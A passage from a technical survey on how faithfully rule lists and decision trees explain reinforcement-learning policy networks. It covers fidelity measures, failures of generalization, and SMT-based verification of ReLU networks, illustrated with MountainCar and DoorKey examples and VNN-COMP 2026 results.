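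Calculating the certificate requires the explanation's value in every state and the network's visit weights. Anyone with that information can calculate both returns and subtract them, so the agreement between the last two columns is less impressive than it looks. The certificate does add a breakdown by state, which shows where disagreements reduce the return most. Calculating it also requires a complete model of the environment and a list of its states, which are rarely available for a policy with continuous observations.

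A rule list with a small certificate can still describe the network poorly. The six-clause lists for the fully trained networks always reach the goal, but the networks may fail up to 5% of the time, so a reader who relied on the clauses to describe the network would miss those failures. Garrido-Merchán describes an edited list as a repaired program, not a faithful clone.

### Errors where the actions are almost equally good

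Pokou (2026), in *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, studies approximations of optimal policies and uses a version of the identity that weights states by how often the approximation visits them. Each wrong action reduces value by the difference between the value of the best action and that of the action taken. If there are only two actions, this loss equals the action margin, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. An error in a state with a margin of 0.01 therefore reduces value by a hundredth as much as one in a state with a margin of 1, if the approximation visits both equally often.

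Pokou calculated optimal policies for seven inventory problems and four queueing problems, each with a few hundred states, then trained several kinds of classifier to copy them. Over 15 seeds, the classifiers' errors were concentrated in states with small margins. Reinforcement learning methods that first estimate the value of each action made errors over a wider range of margins.

| Method, inventory problems | States with the wrong action | Loss in value |
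|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 4.08% | 0.099 |
| Neural classifier | 1.17% | 0.008 |
| Neural classifier, trained with extra weight on small margins | 0.83% | 0.010 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 21.01% | 1.144 |

The classifier with the fewest errors didn't have the smallest loss, although the difference between the two neural classifiers is well within the variation between seeds.

The optimal policy changes its action where the margin is zero, so errors concentrated at small margins gather around the decision boundary, where they are hardest to detect from return. This is reassuring for someone who only wants a good controller, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know where a network changes its action.

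These margins are differences in long-run value, whereas the scores in a policy network trained with PPO determine the probability of each action. Two actions with nearly equal scores are about equally likely to be chosen, but the wrong choice may still be disastrous. The identity also compares an approximation with an optimal policy. A trained network makes mistakes, and departing from one of them can raise the return, as in the key-and-door experiment.

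### Agreement beyond the visited states

Garrido-Merchán's second experiment changed the environment after fitting the explanations. It used DoorKey, a similar task from the MiniGrid library with a variable grid size. The study trained 15 networks on an 8 by 8 grid and fitted rule lists and trees to their behaviour. It then ran the networks, rule lists and trees on 6 by 6 and 16 by 16 grids without further training.

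The rule lists and some of the trees used relations, such as "facing the key" or "the next step on the shortest path to the door". The other trees used each object's row and column. The table gives their returns and typical sizes.

| Policy | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 16 by 16 | Clauses or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | – |
| Rule list with relations | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 |
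| CART tree with relations | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 |
| VIPER tree with relations | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 |
| CART tree with coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 |
| VIPER tree with coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 |

According to the paper's introduction, the coordinate trees match the network on grids of the training size, but their returns there were only about half to two-thirds of the network's. They failed completely on the other grids. Since the network still did well on those grids, the trees must have chosen different actions in states that the network visits.

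Different conditions can pick out the same states in one environment and different states in another. Suppose a wall is in column 4 of the training grid. "The agent's column is 5 or more" and "the agent is past the wall" are then true in the same states, so no test on that grid can tell them apart. If the wall is in column 8 of a larger grid, an agent in column 6 satisfies the first condition but not the second. The data constrain an explanation's boundary only in the states the agent visits. Elsewhere, the boundary depends on which conditions the fitting method had available and which it happened to choose.

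Agreement on the training grid also poorly predicted which relational explanation would transfer best. In held-out states from that grid, the rule lists matched the network about 91% of the time and the relational trees about 99%, yet they transferred equally well. Garrido-Merchán concludes that fidelity on the training distribution is the wrong measure for this task. That is fair if the goal is a policy that works on every grid, but the list doesn't explain what the network does in the 9% of states where they differ. The nine clauses are also less simple than their number suggests, because one of their conditions runs a shortest-path search.

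Earlier work found the same problem inside language models. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* trained small models to match brackets, then simplified the internal values that determine which earlier symbols a model attends to. Reducing these values to four dimensions still gave nearly 100% agreement with the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified version often differed from it, and so understated the original's ability. A different simplification, which let the model attend to only one earlier symbol at a time, did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so testing only that version would have overstated the original's ability.

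*Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how models develop during training, argues that checking an explanation on the distribution that produced it can give an illusion of understanding. It recommends tests in which the proposed mechanism should still work but any shortcuts should fail. Changing the grid size and raising the velocity required at the flag in MountainCar are both tests of this kind.

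### What a fidelity report should state

The MountainCar rule list at the start of this section could truthfully carry the label "99% fidelity". To judge such a figure, a reader needs to know:

- **The target.** Whether the explanation describes the network's argmax action or its sampled actions, and whether it includes any processing before or after the network.
- **The inputs.** How the test states arose, whose episodes they came from, where those episodes started, and whether the fitting data included any of the same episodes. If the explanation may replace the network, the report should give a rate for the explanation's own visits as well.
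- **The uncertainty.** The number of states and of separate episodes, with an interval for the rate. An interval based on episodes is safer, because states within an episode resemble each other.
- **A reference.** The disagreement rate of the best single-action rule on the same inputs.
- **The rate near the boundary.** How the test found boundary points, what counted as near, and how it scaled inputs with different units, such as position and velocity.
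- **The errors themselves.** Which actions the explanation confuses, and in which states. Confusing left with idle may matter much less than confusing left with right.
- **Both returns.** The return of the explanation and of the network from the same starting states, reported separately from fidelity and including the worst episodes. An average over all starts would largely hide the one MountainCar start in twenty from which the car never escapes.
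- **Changed conditions.** The disagreement rate after a change that the network is supposed to handle, such as a new grid size or a different starting range.

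## Proving that an explanation matches, or finding a counterexample

Testing sampled inputs can reveal a disagreement between the explanation and the network but can't rule one out, unless there are few enough inputs to test them all. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that most stand-in models have to agree with the original only on a finite set of examples, whereas a "faithful" one has to agree on every input in a stated domain. For a ReLU network, this stricter condition can be checked with a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist.

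### One query per rule

For each rule, a solver searches the domain for an input that satisfies the rule's conditions but for which the network selects a different action. In a rule list, those conditions include that no earlier rule applies. If the solver finds such an input, it returns it, and anyone can confirm the disagreement by running the network on it. If the solver proves that no such input exists for any rule, and every input falls under some rule, the explanation matches the network on the whole domain.

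The network has to become constraints too. Its weighted sums are already linear equations. A ReLU with input s and output z becomes

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, and (z = 0 or z = s).

The two inequalities make z at least as large as the ReLU's output, and the either-or condition stops it from being larger. The network's argmax differs from the rule's action if at least one other action has a higher score, or has an equal score and wins the tie.

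The one-unit MountainCar network computes z = max(0, v) and scores left at 0.001, idle at 0 and right at z, with ties going to left. Suppose the proposed explanation is the rule list "if v > 0, push right; otherwise push left". The list switches actions at v = 0, where the ReLU changes state, but the network pushes right only when v > 0.001.

To refute the first rule, the solver needs a velocity above 0 at which the network doesn't push right, which means z ≤ 0.001. It has two cases to consider:

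- If z = 0, the constraint z ≥ v makes v zero or negative, which contradicts v > 0.
- If z = v, then v has to be above 0 and at most 0.001, so v = 0.0005 is a solution.

At v = 0.0005 the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0.0005, so the network pushes left where the rule gives right. The second rule has no counterexample, because z can't exceed 0.001 when v is zero or negative. If the author moves the threshold to 0.001, both queries return no, which proves that the corrected list gives the same action as the network at every position and velocity.

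Random testing would probably have caught this error, since the gap between 0 and 0.001 covers 0.7% of the observation space. If the proposed threshold had been 0.000999, a thousand evenly spread samples would have missed the smaller gap about 99% of the time, while the solver would still have had only two cases to check.

In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) presented a first encoding for comparing two networks with an SMT solver, which combines a search over either-or choices with arithmetic. They warn that network size severely limits the approach.

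### Why surplus units can make a proof harder

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so 64 hidden units give 2^64 combinations. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by first calculating the range of each unit's input. If the range is entirely negative or entirely positive, the unit's state is fixed. Otherwise, the tool can enclose the ReLU between two straight lines, as Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. If the input s lies between l and u, the output lies between λs and λ(s − l), where λ = u/(u − l).

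For the corrected rule "if v ≤ 0.001, push left", v runs from −0.07 to 0.001 and λ is about 0.014. The upper line reaches its highest value, 0.001, at v = 0.001. The score for right therefore never exceeds the score for left, so the tool proves the rule without treating the unit's on and off states separately. When the lines are too loose to settle a query, the tool splits the input region, or fixes a unit as on or off, and tries again on each part.

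Dead and always-on units add little work, because a tool can tell from their ranges whether they are on or off. Cancelling units are harder to handle. In the earlier example, the effects of two copies of max(0, p + 0.5), where p is the position, cancel in the score for left. A tool that bounds each copy separately can only conclude that their combined effect lies between about −0.43 and 0.43, which is too wide to check a boundary that depends on a difference of 0.001. The tool therefore has to split on these units even though they never affect the action.

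One benchmark in the annual competition for verification tools uses this effect. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units whose state is unsettled. The two best tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, still solved all 120 instances, which included some of the original networks, and the next best solved 108. Surplus capacity can therefore make an explanation harder to prove without making it less correct.

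### Agreement outside a margin

A user may not need the explanation to match the network on every input. A weaker property allows mismatches where the scores are close, requiring only that no other action's score exceed the score of the rule's action by more than some margin δ. With δ = 0.001, the list that switches at v = 0 passes, because left leads right by less than 0.001 throughout the gap. But the single rule "always push right" also passes, even though it disagrees with the network on half the observation space, because the network's score for left leads by exactly 0.001 at zero or negative velocities.

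Excluding inputs by their distance from the boundary works better here. If we leave out velocities within 0.001 of the boundary, the list still passes, while "always push right" fails at v = −0.05. But this is easy only because we know where the boundary is. It is harder for a deeper network, because the solver would have to find an input where the explanation is wrong and also prove that the network's action stays the same at every nearby input.

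Teuber and colleagues compare several definitions of equivalence between two networks. For policies with discrete actions, a match needs top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to give the same action the highest score. ε-equivalence, which requires the outputs to differ by less than ε, is the wrong test. Multiplying all of one network's scores by 1,000 breaks ε-equivalence without changing any action, while raising its score for left from 0.001 to 0.002 barely changes the outputs but moves the decision boundary.

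Teuber and colleagues built a tool that tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. For ε-equivalence, its median speedup over earlier tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons, but the technique didn't help with Top-1 equivalence. They therefore propose a property based on the confidence that softmax gives each answer, and their tool certified 327% more queries for it than α,β-CROWN did. A confidence threshold makes sense only if the network's probabilities vary enough. In the one-unit MountainCar network, no action has a probability above about 35%, so a threshold of 50% would exempt every input.

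A user can also claim that the rules match the network only in a region where they pass the check. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models that use an interpretable model inside a chosen region and the black box everywhere else.

### Agreement on reachable states

A checker could also prove agreement only on states that the agent can reach from a given set of start states. Chang and colleagues calculate such reachable sets for a related purpose. They find all the states that the system can reach from the start set in the next few steps under the policy, enclose them in a rectangle, and repeat from that rectangle. A checker could add to each rule the condition that the state lies in one of these rectangles.

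The rectangles include some states that the agent never reaches, so a counterexample may be a state that never occurs. A "no" still means that the explanation and the network agree in every state reachable within the chosen number of steps. If they agree in every state the network can reach, both produce the same episodes, so the result holds whichever is in control.

A check that covers too few steps can miss a counterexample. In a standard MountainCar episode, the one-unit network first pushes the car left from rest, and the velocity stays at or below zero for at least 20 steps, so the list that switches at v = 0 would pass a 20-step check. But a car that starts at position −0.55 turns round near −0.78 after roughly 40 steps. Its velocity is then rising by less than 0.0008 per step, so its first positive velocity must fall between 0 and 0.001, where the list disagrees with the network.

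### Rules that apply, fit together and cover every input

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies how hard it is to check rules that people have extracted from a network. A rule applies to a network if its conclusion holds for every input that satisfies its conditions. Wurm considers four types:

| Type | Conditions | MountainCar example |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | intervals on single inputs (axis-aligned) | If v > 0.001, push right |
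| Oblique | inequalities on weighted sums | If p + 10v > −0.3, push right |
| M-of-N | at least, at most or exactly a given number of conditions hold | If at least two of p > −0.5, v > 0 and p + 10v > 0 hold, push right |
| Monotonicity | a comparison between two inputs | If the network pushes right at one velocity, it also does so at any higher velocity |

A set of rules is consistent if some network could satisfy them all. It is exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. Neither property depends on the network that the rules are meant to explain. For example, "if v > 0.001, push left; otherwise push right" is consistent and exhaustive, but wrong about every action of the one-unit network.

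If all the rules apply to a network, they must be consistent, because the network satisfies all of them. A proof of equality therefore only needs to show that the rules apply and are exhaustive. The rules "if v > 0.001, push right" and "if v < 0.001, push left" both apply to the one-unit network, but neither covers v = 0.001. A query for an input that satisfies no rule's conditions would find this gap. Trees, and rule lists with a final default rule, cover every input automatically.

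| Check, for ReLU networks | Propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules | Monotonicity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules apply to this network? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Are they consistent? | coNP-hard | always yes |
| Are they exhaustive? | coNP-hard | always no |

The last two answers for monotonicity rules are trivial because every constant function satisfies every such rule. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists. Teuber and colleagues prove that Top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete.

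Wurm's proof, like that of Stargalla and colleagues for counting regions, turns a logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the formula can be true. We can find out whether the output reaches 1 by checking the rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is less than 1". This rule is short, so all the difficulty comes from the network, and a short explanation can be as hard to check as a long one.

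Wurm also proves that a consistent and exhaustive set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules can describe a ReLU network only if the network's output is constant. The proof concerns numerical outputs, which one can alter slightly without breaking any rule. The two-rule MountainCar list chooses between three actions, which leaves no room for slight changes, so the theorem doesn't affect it. The theorem also doesn't cover rules whose conclusions refer to the input, such as "set the force to 0.8p + 0.4".

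Because of the hardness results, no known tool can guarantee an answer in reasonable time for every large network. A time-out is not evidence for or against the explanation. But the hardness results concern the worst cases, and particular networks may be easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

### Verifying the tree in place of the network

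Once a tree provably equals a network, anything proved about the tree's actions also holds for the network. Chang and colleagues therefore verify their exact trees but keep running the network. Their experiments test whether the controller reaches its goal, not whether the tree matches the network, because the conversion proof already establishes the match.

The tree requires less work from the solver. For the one-unit network, the tree's constraints are (right or v ≤ 0.001) and (left or v > 0.001), with no variable for the hidden unit. If both comparisons were strict, no action would satisfy the constraints at v = 0.001, and the solver would treat that velocity as impossible.

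In MountainCar, they asked whether a car starting at rest between −0.11 and −0.1 always reaches the flag in time. This range is a twentieth as wide as the standard one and lies further up the right-hand slope. In CartPole, they asked whether the pole would end within 12 degrees of upright. They tried two methods. One-shot verification links a copy of the policy for every time step into a single large query. Recursive verification works through the rectangles of reachable states a step or two at a time.

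| Method and task | Result |
|---|---|
| One-shot, MountainCar | The one-unit network took over 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps, and its three-leaf tree beyond 64 |
| One-shot, CartPole | Every controller took over 60,000 seconds beyond 10 steps |
| Recursive, MountainCar, 200 steps | Up to 21 times faster with the tree |
| Recursive, CartPole, 25 steps | Up to 2 times faster with the tree |

Verifying a network with a single hidden unit exceeded the time limit of almost 17 hours, so most of the difficulty must come from linking the steps together, not from the size of the network. The recursive method avoids this difficulty, but each rectangle adds states that the agent can't reach, so it may fail to verify a controller that works. The 25 CartPole steps are only a twentieth of a full episode.

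The tree's advantage grew with the number of layers in the network. But Chang and colleagues used their own solver and left a fuller comparison with leading verification tools to future work, so the speedup might be smaller with a tool designed for networks.

A fitted tree can't stand in for the network in this way. Bastani and colleagues avoid the problem by using the tree they verify as the policy.

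### How large a network current tools can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025. The competition grew to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026, and the table gives the best 2026 result on six of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network | Inputs covered by each query | Solved |
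|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 hidden units, 5 inputs | ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve (safety of control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 inputs | the whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million parameters, 2 inputs | a whole square | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 (image classification) | 138 million parameters | small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
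| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| Certified training (image classification) | seven-layer convolutional networks | small changes to one image | 38 of 60 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a query is. The VGG16 queries cover only inputs very close to a photograph, where the states of many units may be fixed, and the largest TLL networks have a special structure in which many weights are zero. The number of units that can switch within the region a query covers matters more.

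ACAS Xu is the closest to a typical policy network, since it maps an aircraft's situation to one of five turn advisories. When researchers first verified these networks, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered every query within a limit of 116 seconds. Checking a ten-rule list for a policy network with two layers of 64 units and a handful of inputs therefore looks feasible, although a rule that covers much of the input space may be harder to check than an ACAS Xu query. But checking a tree with 5,000 leaves one leaf at a time would take almost a week at 116 seconds per leaf.

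Whether a query gets solved can depend on the tool. On 80 queries about the stability of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all, while no other tool proved any property. A new benchmark, isomorphic_acasxu, may be the closest to equivalence checking. Its name suggests that it compares ACAS Xu networks, and its file format allows a query to refer to more than one network, but Ladner and colleagues don't describe it. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 46 of the 50 instances and found counterexamples in the other four.

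### From the verified model to the deployed network

A verification tool can be wrong when it reports that no counterexample exists. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN found 45 and PyRAT found only seven. SobolBox uses sampling and optimisation to conclude that there is no counterexample, so its developers describe these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

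Running the network once can confirm a counterexample, but it can't confirm a tool's answer that none exists. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check. In the meantime, a user can check the answer with a second tool, or add a small error to the explanation and see whether the original tool finds it.

Rounding is another problem, because many tools analyse the network as if it used exact numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. A tolerance of 0.0001 could wrongly refute the corrected MountainCar list at v = 0.00105, where the scores for left and right differ by only 0.00005. In 2026, counterexamples that relied on the tolerance still earned points but no longer counted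 as evidence against a tool that had proved the property.

A proof can account for rounding by bounding it. If rounding changes each score by at most e, it changes the difference between two scores by at most 2e. A solver can check that the rule's action scores more than 2e above every other action. Where this holds, the deployed network takes the rule's action despite rounding. The check always fails in a thin strip along the decision boundary, where the top scores are equal or nearly equal. The proof has to exclude that strip, which a user can test separately on the deployed network.

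A proof about a converted tree applies to the deployed network only if the conversion is exact for that network. The solver should use the weights as the computer stores them, not rounded decimals from a printout.

Somani (2026) faces similar problems with language models in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, and uses a solver to check simple programs that explain how parts of a model choose a closing quotation mark or bracket. The proofs cover a version of the calculation that uses exact fractions, but the software that runs the model rounds its arithmetic, so Somani also runs the software and compares the results.

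In a model the size of GPT-2, small extracted parts repeatedly matched the full model almost exactly, but the match was not exact beyond the data used to extract them. For the bracket task, an exact match required all 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. For quotation marks, Somani replaced some heads with short programs, adjusted the weights that read their output, and proved that the resulting circuit made the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. Because of these changes, the proof does not apply to the original trained model.
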